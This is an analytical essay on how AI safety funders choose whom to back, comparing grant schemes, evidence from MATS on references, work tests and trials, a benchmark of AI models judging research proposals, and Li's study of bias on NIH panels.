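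The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, also favours organisations. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.33 million of recommended grants, about 86% of it for AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Three named individuals account for about $690,000, or 2%. Including a research programme named after its leader would raise this to about 4%.

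But nearly all of SFF's grants are for "general support", so recipients can change their plans much as an HHMI investigator can. Funding a new organisation is also largely a bet on its founders. The small share going to individuals therefore understates how much funders rely on judgements of people.

Funders have committed tens of millions of dollars over several years to calls for proposals. Schmidt Sciences gave more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects it selected in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pool of over £27 million, and its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The AI companies' own fund, worth over $10 million, chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund named no new recipients in 2026 and seems to be winding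 down.

### Who judges, and on what?

The table compares six philanthropic schemes. One, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), closed in August 2026, and its host, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The other five were still active in late 2026. One of these, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), pools money from several donors.

| Scheme | Who judges | What an applicant submits | Written criteria | Published reasons |
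|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A staff grantmaker and usually one other person | A short form or proposal, unless staff make the first approach | For open calls | Brief, for some large grants |
| LTFF (closed) | Mostly part-time fund managers | An application | A detailed list from its offshoot, the ARM Fund | In reports covering grants up to March 2024 |
| Transformative AI Fund | A full-time head, with advisers | An application, at any time | Subject areas and usual grant sizes | Promised every quarter, but none by November |
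| SFF | About 40 "Speculators", then 12 recommenders and the funders | One form for both stages | Tallinn's priorities | Amounts from each group of judges, without explanations |
| AISTOF | Its founder | Nothing formal | None | Few |
| Manifund's regrantors | One regrantor | A public project page | No common list | For each grant |

Funders say little publicly about how they use references. One exception is Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which describes an earlier scheme whose main funder was Tallinn. The scheme chose about five evaluators for their reasoning and for networks that included applicants and their references. An evaluator who knows the referee can ask better questions and knows how far to trust the answers. Weaver's officers at the Rockefeller Foundation had much the same advantage.

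### Coefficient Giving

A grantmaker at Coefficient may start with a proposal or with a problem that nobody has offered to work on. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement with the technical team in which trainees do both. They process proposals and write up investigations, but they also interview outside experts about neglected problems and try to persuade researchers to work on them. Manifund reports that Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own searches.

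People can also respond to calls on set topics. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, first submitted a short expression of interest. For Project Tailwind, which opened in September, Coefficient published a list of organisations it wants someone to start. Founders can ask for anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

At Coefficient, a grantmaker investigates and recommends a grant, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, and a decision this fast presumably depended heavily on who he was.

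Coefficient's public database lists neither this grant nor the one to Resolution, but Coefficient has briefly explained a few large grants in its announcements. It justified more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, partly by citing Redwood's record of starting important lines of research.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants from 2017, averaging about $43,000. It relied on managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager argues that full-time grantmakers lose touch with such work and rarely know any area deeply enough to back an overlooked or "low status" idea with conviction. The LTFF's managers didn't often put numbers on their judgements; one reply in a discussion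 of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) guessed that they made explicit estimates for 5–20% of grants.

ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a more formal procedure. One manager investigates the application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Specialists then check matters such as charity law, and almost every approved grant passes.

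Averaging scores makes it hard for one enthusiastic manager to get a grant approved. If one manager gives an application 5 and three others give it 1, it averages 2 and fails. The same application would probably succeed under a rule like that of Impetus Grants, where one strong supporter is usually enough.

The ARM Fund considers an applicant's past work, but is open to people with no experience in AI safety if they show other signs of promise. It also looks for a clear account of how the work would reduce risk, and asks whether more money would help and whether funders would learn something from the grant. It will back projects that are likely to fail if success would be valuable enough, but tries to screen out work that could speed up dangerous AI. By late 2026 it was funding only opportunities it found itself.

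The LTFF closed partly because grants to individuals carried more legal risk and took more time for its host charity than grants to organisations. The departing manager had begun to consider fewer unusual grants as a result. Similarly, SFF can't recommend money for an independent researcher unless a charity has agreed to receive it. Some of the preference for organisations may therefore come from administrative convenience rather than a view about who does the best research.

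The manager also thought the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so a new team should not inherit its name. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* therefore asks donors to judge the new team by its own reports. The new team usually gives $10,000–$150,000 and hopes open applications will bring in projects it would not have thought to ask for.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

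An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first goes to the Speculators, whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser selects. Each has a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000 for quick grants. If one of them approves, the applicant usually gets money within a month and qualifies for the main round. SFF says more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants, so in practice an applicant has to convince one trusted person before the main judges will look at the application.

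The 12 recommenders then state how valuable each extra amount of money would be to each project. Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for project A at 10 points and the second at 4, and the same amounts for project B at 7 and 6. With $300,000 to direct, the recommender would give $100,000 to A and $200,000 to B. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns directing money in this way (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder decides how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

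The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allows a few recommenders to fund something the others don't favour. In 2025 it recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, and 97% of that came from one group of three recommenders. SFF partly balances this with an imaginary recommender whose preferences are the average of everyone's, which accounted for $3.6 million that year.

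The 2026 main round was much larger, at $63 million, because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The chief executive of the company that runs the process said the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund had not gone forward. SFF now asks a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. It also withdrew support from one independent researcher over public statements it found objectionable, so it can judge people on much more than their research.

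Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses a version of the same method and expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Individuals can apply without a charity behind them. Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that funders can follow any mix of evaluators, bring their own or choose projects directly. If two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, according to *Lightcone Commons*.

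### Funders that trust one person

AISTOF has no panel. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded it in 2023 and does most of the work. It has made more than 150 grants. A commenter on *Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal for a new funding scheme, considers AISTOF the best funder in the field. According to the commenter, a donor picks one trusted person, tells that person what kind of recipient to look for, and then does little beyond reading regular spending reports.

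Outsiders can't easily check that opinion. AISTOF has no open application, but it makes some of its grants on Manifund's platform, and Manifund suggests that researchers post a proposal there. Manifund estimates in its grant database that AISTOF gave $25 million in 2026, but can itemise only 9% of what AISTOF has given since it began.

Manifund has spread this kind of trust across many people since 2023. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). For the next programme, Manifund proposed starting each regrantor with about $100,000 and giving more to those who make exciting grants. A regrantor can approach someone or pick from the projects on the site without a committee's agreement. Manifund then publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons.

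In 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who wanted to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models but wasn't sure he should. The grant paid for five weeks he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of leading AI models.

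Manifund argues that a few such successes can justify the whole programme. Its main example is a $143,000 grant to Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the programme's total cost. But Manifund counts later funding from Coefficient as the return, so the calculation shows that the regrantors picked a group Coefficient would come to value, not necessarily that they picked good research.

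### A government scheme

AI Forge, by contrast, gives project grants. The program, which the NSF runs with DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds American universities to work on topics such as understanding how AI models work internally and keeping them under control. Applicants to the second round had to submit an abstract by 6 November 2026, and awards are about $1.5 million for one year. HHMI now promises an investigator about the same amount per year, but an AI Forge award is for a specific piece of research and lasts a much shorter time.

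### Why do grantmakers rely on people?

The reason funders give most often for their choices is lack of time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's staff writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check opportunities for them. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on its AI teams, so committing $1 billion in a year means each person commits about $23 million. A grantmaker with that much to commit can't examine every line of a research plan, and may reasonably prefer to give more to a team that has already done well.

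Manifund makes a related case for regrantors, arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. This is plausible for the first few grants. It also means that Manifund is choosing regrantors partly for their contacts, and it openly lists "dealflow", the supply of opportunities that reach someone, alongside taste as a quality to look for.

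Plans in this field can also go out of date within months. Neuronpedia was a concept for a game when it received $2,500 from Manifund's regrantors in July 2023. It later became a set of open tools for studying how AI models work internally, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used. If a funder had held its founder to the original plan, the money would have gone toward the game instead.

Some work is too uncertain for a plan to mean much. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, an anonymous grantmaker wants to fund highly competent people who are still confused about what to do and will spend time working it out. This grantmaker prefers people seen "doing good things in the wild" to those with good applications, and usually has at least a short call with candidates. The grantmaker considers it acceptable to fund friends, but not partners.

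The same grantmaker mostly won't fund tests of AI models' abilities, research into their internal workings, or methods for controlling models that may be misaligned. This policy leaves recipients free to choose a project only if they already share the grantmaker's view of which problems matter. An HHMI investigator has to satisfy a panel every few years, but the panel doesn't represent one side of a dispute about the whole field.

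The GTR AI Safety Fund says it backs people at any stage of their careers, rather than fixed projects. It still asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and it aims to give a first response within 21 days.

### Proposals to divide the work differently

Grant applicants usually have to identify something the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and show that they can carry it out. Someone with a good idea but no time to pursue it therefore has little reason to apply, and a capable manager without an idea can't apply. One proposal that gained attention in 2026 is to have specialists identify the gaps and design the projects, so that grantmakers only have to decide whether a candidate can carry out an agreed plan.

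The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does something like this. It takes ideas from people who don't expect to lead the project. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each idea, then helps find a leader and funders. Another organisation, Atlas Computing, wants to make finding and defining neglected problems a full-time job.

This arrangement probably suits new organisations better than research. Research taste includes choosing the problem, so a researcher who receives a finished plan has little chance to use their own. The funder would rely on the specialist's taste instead, and would need some way to judge it.

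*We’re building grantmaking.ai* describes an attempt to make such judgements visible. Reviewers publish what they think deserves funding, so donors can eventually see whose picks turned out well. The first round, which closed in July 2026, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 projects.

*Alignment Fellowship* describes a tentative plan to pay about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit, because repeatedly explaining their work to funders distracts good researchers and distorts what they do. Members of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, would each have one vote, which they could pass to someone they trusted.

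A commenter suggested replacing the vote with researchers' ratings of each other, using a method called Eigentrust. Researchers would rate colleagues on their research and on their taste in people and ideas, and ratings from people whose taste was rated highly would count for more. In a simple version, each person divides one unit of trust among the others, and a person's weight is the sum of the shares they receive, each multiplied by the giver's weight.

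Suppose Xavier, Yusuf and a newcomer, Nina, give their full trust to Wendy, who divides hers equally between Xavier and Nina. The weights settle at 50% for Wendy, 25% each for Xavier and Nina, and nothing for Yusuf. Now suppose Wendy trusts only Xavier, and Yusuf switches his trust from Wendy to Nina. Nina still has one supporter, Yusuf, but nobody trusts him, so her weight falls to zero.

The method can therefore quickly raise an unknown researcher's standing if the right person notices them. It also gives great influence to whoever is well regarded at the start, so the commenter wanted to begin with skilled people who disagree about how hard alignment is and which approaches are promising. The commenter built a demo, but *Alignment Fellowship* was a request for advice, not an announcement of grants.

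Other commenters objected mainly to the original vote. They expected candidates to campaign for support, and doubted that people who are good at research are also good at judging who else will be. One suggested having about ten nominators, unknown even to each other, with the donor making the final choice. Another proposed using prediction markets to predict which proposals a busy, hard-to-please expert would favour, then funding the top few unless the expert objected. A reply pointed out that the market would reproduce the expert's blind spots, and that anyone who bet on an idea the expert had wrongly dismissed would lose the bet.

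## What can stand in for a track record when an alignment researcher is new?

HHMI requires at least seven years in an independent post, so its judges can read several papers that a candidate wrote without a former supervisor. An alignment funder often has to judge someone with a year or two of experience and one paper, and the paper's central idea may have come from a mentor. Even if the idea was the researcher's own, a record that short depends heavily on luck.

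Funders assessing new researchers rely on proxies such as references, training programmes and work tests. Most of the published evidence on how well these proxies work in alignment comes from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 new AI safety researchers per cohort with experienced mentors for roughly three months. MATS (2026) is an unsigned set of 31 analyses, hosted outside the programme's website, that draws on its application records, mentors' ratings and alumni publications. It covers admissions decisions rather than funding decisions, but the programme and funders judge similar people on similar evidence.

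The analyses mostly measure performance by mentors' ratings of fellows' technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these scores. It attributes this to a halo effect, though good fellows may simply be good at all four. Either way, the ratings are closer to a mentor's overall impression of a fellow than to a measure of research taste.

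### References

A good referee has seen things that an application can't show, such as who thought of the question and how quickly the researcher dropped a bad idea. A second reference is more useful when the second referee formed their opinion independently of the first.

Suppose one applicant in ten is strong, and a referee endorses 60% of strong applicants and 15% of the rest. Among 1,000 applicants, the referee will endorse 60 of the 100 strong ones and 135 of the 900 others. An endorsement therefore raises the chance that an applicant is strong from 10% to about 31%. If a second referee is equally accurate and judges independently, both will endorse 36 strong applicants and about 20 others, which raises the chance to 64%. If the second referee repeats the first one's opinion, the chance stays at 31%.

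The table adds some less tidy cases.

| What the funder has | Chance that the applicant is strong |
|---|---|
| No reference | 10% |
| One endorsement | 31% |
| Two independent endorsements | 64% |
| Two endorsements, where the second referee always repeats the first | 31% |
| Two endorsements, where the second referee repeats the first half the time | 38% |
| Two endorsements that the applicant found by asking five independent people | 38% |
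| One endorsement from a generous referee, who endorses 90% of strong applicants and 60% of the rest | 14% |

Applicants can game references by asking many people and listing only those who endorse them. An ordinary applicant who asks five people will find at least two willing to endorse them about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% if they ask only two. Funders rarely know how many people an applicant asked.

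MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in the summer 2026 round, mentors put 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation on their ranked lists, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. This comparison overstates the difference, because the other applicants include 412 with no recorded references, and mentors ranked only three of them. Among applicants with at least one reference, the figures are 19.6% and 8.9%, which is still a large gap.

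References are less useful for predicting how fellows perform once admitted. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in an earlier cohort. Those with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the rest, but knowing about the referee added no predictive value beyond central reviewers' existing scores. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning had lower ratings than the rest, 7.18 against 7.67, although applicants with such referees were more likely to be selected in the 2026 round. The samples are small, and because the analyses recorded only where referees worked, not what they wrote, they can't show how accurate any referee's judgement was.

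Standardised mentor evaluations might help. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that MATS recommended them after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. If mentors scored every trainee on the same scale, a funder could see whether a glowing reference was unusual for that mentor.

### Admission to a mentorship programme

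Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 804 reached the mentors, 189 made at least one mentor's ranked list and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model did much of the early sorting. For empirical research, it graded applicants on research skills (50% of a composite score), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%).

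But a place mainly shows that a mentor wanted the applicant for that mentor's kind of work. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the programme chose people to fit mentors' preferences "rather than on the basis of their original research ideas". MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that mentors who study the internal workings of AI models favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills.

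PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, had a similar difficulty. In the comments on Kidd's post, its research director said that selection for one of its schemes was closely correlated with his own research tastes and those of a few colleagues. Selecting this way may build a coherent group, but it may also reject applicants who have good taste of a different kind.

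Applicants can tailor their answers to a programme's views. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored their answers against a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. The question may screen out people who have thought little about AI safety, but it also favours anyone who has learned the accepted answer.

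Even the full application predicts performance poorly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says application data explained less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but its figures for three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. The two higher figures are probably overestimates. They come from models that fitted at least seven measures to 67 and 55 people, and seven meaningless measures would explain more than a tenth of the variation in groups that small. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four cohorts even though MATS changed its selection process, but this may be because mentors adjust their standards to the fellows they have.

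A rejection is weak evidence too. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Some returning applicants had presumably improved, while others may have been good the first time, and the data can't distinguish the two groups.

### What happens to MATS alumni?

According to its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years, and they had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. MATS also reports that about 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded an active start-up in the field. Several of these start-ups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus, are well known.

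These outcomes are impressive, but MATS has not published a comparison with similar applicants it turned down. People chosen over hundreds of other applicants would often have found work in AI safety anyway. A job in the field also shows that employers value someone's skills, which may have little to do with how well that person chooses problems. Comparable figures from other alignment fellowships are hard to find.

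MATS alumni think the programme improved both their abilities and their credentials. In an opt-in survey by MATS, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A funder who later sees the MATS place, the connections and the reference may treat them as three separate pieces of evidence, although all three come from the same few months.

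### Work tests

A work test gives every applicant the same task, so the result depends less on whom they know. But a task short enough to set and mark may not test the abilities that research requires.

MATS used a standard coding test for several years. Its analysis *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that a randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. But the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight.

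That recommendation may go too far. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and somebody who got in with a poor coding score had probably impressed the reviewers in another way. This selection can hide a real benefit of coding skill. The results show that the test can't rank admitted applicants, but it might still help screen out weak ones.

In 2026 MATS also tried to test research taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that, of the 393 applicants who took the test, mentors ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. Test scores barely correlated with the composite score (0.03), so the test seems to measure something that the rest of the application missed. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the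 first part of the test to the composite improved predictions of who would be ranked, though the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

But mentors could choose whether to use the taste test, and those who did presumably looked at the scores. Their rankings therefore partly reflect the test and can't independently confirm that it works. Mentors' ratings of the fellows they took on would be better evidence, but that cohort had only just begun when the analyses appeared in May.

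Graders caught 24 applicants misusing AI on the taste test, and those applicants averaged 64.2 points, almost exactly the same as people with the top grade. Anyone who cheated more carefully would have looked like an excellent judge of research. A live discussion or a longer task with questions about each decision would make cheating harder. Some mentors have set problems that take about ten hours, according to MATS's *Program Overview*, but long tests favour people with free time.

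### Short research trials

A trial of several weeks is closer to real research. The mentor can see how a newcomer responds when an experiment fails, which applications rarely show. But the newcomer can still look good by choosing a safe project or by accepting a good one from the mentor.

A trial can also find people whom a scoring system would reject. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of his trainees who applied in 2026 failed the central screening, but eight of them still made a mentor's ranked list. Another 892 empirical applicants failed at that stage and did not advance by another route, and none of them made a list. The rankings of the eight may have come from Nanda himself, in which case they show only that he still liked people he had already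 chosen. If they came from other mentors, they would be strong evidence for trials.

MATS is itself a trial for a longer extension of six to 12 months. Roughly 80% of fellows who apply for the extension get it, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, so a funder can't learn much from an acceptance. If a quarter of applicants were strong, and the programme accepted every strong applicant, an acceptance would raise the chance that a fellow was strong only from 25% to 31%. A funder would learn more from the mentor's reasons than from the result.

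Three months may also be too short for taste to show. In a discussion of the 2023 programme, MATS said that the top one to five scholars plausibly accounted for most of its impact, but that judging a scholar's research and career usually took another three to 12 months. Written plans don't seem to speed this up. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts) and practically not at all with later publications.

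### Papers, forum posts and earlier grants

A paper is evidence that somebody can finish research and satisfy referees or readers, but it is weaker evidence of taste, as any short record is. Newcomers can also raise their paper count by splitting results into several papers or joining projects that already have a clear route to publication. Citations usually arrive too late to help, and early ones partly reflect how well known the co-authors are.

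Earlier publications predict later ones. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that reviewers' scores for publication record were the strongest single predictor in the two most recent cohorts. But MATS tested its models on the same small groups it had used to build them, and the models predicted only whether someone would publish, not whether the work would be good. Relying on papers would also exclude many people the field has just trained. MATS reported that publication record was still an obstacle for more than 60% of scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort at the end of the programme.

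Forum writing can reveal taste earlier, because a newcomer can choose a question and argue about it without a laboratory or a mentor. A funder can also read old posts to see which predictions held up. Votes and comments are a poor substitute for reading the posts, since they reward agreement, fluency and a familiar name, and an AI model can now supply much of the fluency. There seems to be no published test of whether forum writing predicts good research. The nearest evidence from MATS concerns general involvement in AI safety. How many kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in barely predicted whether mentors would rank them.

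An earlier grant mainly shows what another funder thought, perhaps after reading the same references. But even a grant of a few thousand dollars can serve as a trial if the next funder looks at what the researcher did with the money, including any projects they abandoned and why.

### Why is taste hard to teach?

If programmes could teach taste reliably, funders would have less need to detect it in beginners. MATS has tried to teach it, and some people in the field think the results were mixed because nobody had a good way to tell whether participants' taste had improved.

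People learn to judge well by making many choices and finding out soon afterwards which were right. Research offers few such chances. A fellow may choose one problem in three months, and a bad result could mean that the problem was poor, the experiment was faulty or the fellow was unlucky. In alignment, the most important test may be whether a method works on systems much more capable than today's, and nobody can run that test yet.

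A former leader of PIBBSS described the same difficulty in her reply to Kidd. She had seen many intriguing theoretical projects lead nowhere because nothing guided them or forced them to become concrete. She wanted researchers to check ambitious theory against experiments repeatedly. This would give them faster feedback, but it could also teach them to prefer questions that current models can answer. Kidd thought people who connect theory with experiments often need years to develop, and that the ideal programme for them would last 12 to 24 months.

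Mentors and referees learned under the same conditions, so their experience doesn't guarantee that their own taste is good. One way to examine their taste is to see how often they agree.

### Can AI models recognise a good proposal?

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured agreement among researchers while building a benchmark that asks an AI model which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Two of them built it at Anthropic and the third on its fellowship programme. They hope such tests will help automate safety research, since a system that can't tell good ideas from bad ones will waste a lot of experiments.

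The study began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then generated 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four judges, who scored it first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others.

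The first results are a reason to worry about relying on a single expert. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals before any discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When a researcher still held a judgement with strong confidence after discussion, researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They used each proposal at most ten times. This left 92 pairs, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer for each. To estimate how well an expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. These scores matched the first researcher's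 preference 77% of the time.

Most AI models did no better than chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, but the benchmark is so small that the best of 19 models guessing at random would typically score about as high. Fable 5 may not have just been lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. Many models were swayed by which proposal came first, or by how closely a proposal answered its question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Models released since the summer may do better.

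The human scores have limits too. A reader of the forum post *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The proposals had also passed through several rounds of filtering, so they probably differed less than real applications do. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Longer reading wouldn't necessarily settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

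Even perfect agreement would not show that the experts were right. Suppose two judges are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals are each independently right 87% of the time, they will agree about 77% of the time. But they will agree just as often if each is right only 13% of the time. If they share a mistaken belief, perhaps because they trained in the same places, they can agree on nearly everything and still be wrong. The benchmark measures how well a model predicts researchers' preferences. To find out whether those preferences were good, someone would have to carry out both the preferred and the rejected proposals and compare the results.

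Such a test has the same limit when used on people. A newcomer could do well by learning what the judges like, as some models apparently did. When shown examples of earlier judgements, these models often just checked which techniques particular researchers favoured.

### Which proxies repeat one another?

A new researcher may apply with a MATS place, a mentor's reference, a paper from the mentor's project and a small grant that the mentor's reference helped to win. These four pieces of evidence could come mostly from one mentor's opinion and one good idea. A reference from the mentor's close colleague might add little.

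| Proxy | What it often repeats | When it adds more |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The opinion of another referee | The referee saw different work and judged it alone |
| Programme admission | The CV and references the funder already has | The mentor tested the applicant and explains the choice |
| Work test | Little, if markers don't know who wrote the answer | The task involves choosing between research directions |
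| Short trial | The mentor's choice of problem | The newcomer chose the problem, or dropped a bad one |
| Paper or citations | The mentor's ideas and reputation | The newcomer did the work after leaving the mentor |
| Forum writing | Views already popular in the field | The writer made a specific argument that later events tested |
| Earlier grant | The references behind it | The funder examines what the money produced |

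In principle, several weak signs from different sources can add up to strong evidence. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five measures, including the composite, the coding test and the taste test, put each applicant above the median. Mentors ranked 9% of applicants who were above the median on none and 67% of those who were above it on all five. But only 24 people were above it on all five, and the count predicted rankings no better overall than the composite alone. Part of the pattern also arose because people without a taste test score got no credit for that measure, and mentors were less likely to rank them anyway.

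A funder that can run only one more check on a newcomer should probably choose a work test graded without names or a reference from someone outside the mentor's circle, because these are the most likely to provide information that the rest of the application doesn't. But new information may not be predictive, so the funder still needs to find out whether people who do well on the check go on to do better research.

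## Do alignment grants reward taste or network position?

Alignment funders often back people whom they or their advisers already know. They may do this because they can judge those people more accurately, in which case ignoring connections would discard useful knowledge. Or they may hold people they know to a lower standard, and ignoring connections would remove that bias.

### What each explanation predicts

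If connections give a funder useful information about applicants, connected grantees should do at least as well as unconnected ones held to the same standard, because the funder makes fewer mistakes about them. If the funder instead holds connected applicants to a lower standard, the ones it funds should do worse, because it would have rejected some of them had they been strangers.

The test is harder to interpret when both explanations are true. Suppose 100 connected people and 100 strangers apply, and 30 in each group would do good work. The funder knows the connected applicants well, so 80% of the good ones impress it and only 10% of the rest do. Among strangers, the figures are 60% and 30%. The funder backs everyone who impresses it, then gives another 20 grants as favours to randomly chosen connected applicants who did not.

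| Grantees | Number funded | Number who do good work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, funded on merit | 31 | 24 | 77% |
| Connected, funded as a favour | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| All connected | 51 | 26 | 50% |
| Strangers | 39 | 18 | 46% |

The connected grantees do slightly better on average, even though two in five of their grants were favours, so comparing averages would not reveal the favouritism. It shows only among the weakest connected grantees, 9% of whom do good work. Of the 61 strangers the funder rejected, 20% would have done good work, so 20 grants to them would have produced about four successes rather than two.

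The example also shows how a ban on connections can backfire. The funder has contacts and favours them, and 49% of its grantees do good work. If it knew nobody, it would judge everyone as it judges strangers, and the figure would fall to 46%.

Any such test also needs a measure of success that connections can't improve. A well-connected researcher may find it easier to get a second grant or a good job, regardless of the quality of their work.

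### Li's study of NIH panels

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li used almost 100,000 NIH grant applications to separate reviewers' expertise from their bias. Li counted an applicant as connected to a panel member who had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a reviewer works on closely related questions, so they may judge the application better, but they may also want that area funded.

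Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. NIH applicants need so much preliminary data that they often publish the proposed work even if the NIH turns them down. She therefore matched application titles to papers that the same scientists published within about a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She used citations to those papers to measure the quality of the applications.

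Better scientists are likely to be cited by more panel members, so a simple comparison would not separate the effect of connections from that of merit. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and typically assess eight to ten applications for a meeting, while temporary members assess one or two. The two kinds have similar records, and many scientists serve as both at different times, but permanent members have more influence.

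An applicant's chance of funding rose by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%, when one of those reviewers was a permanent member rather than a temporary one. Li attributes about 0.5 points of this to bias, because applicants gained it regardless of quality. The bias raised an applicant's chance about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would.

But panels also judged applicants more accurately when a permanent member had cited their work. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for these applicants and by 0.67 points for the others, so strong applicants gained more from the connection than weak ones did.

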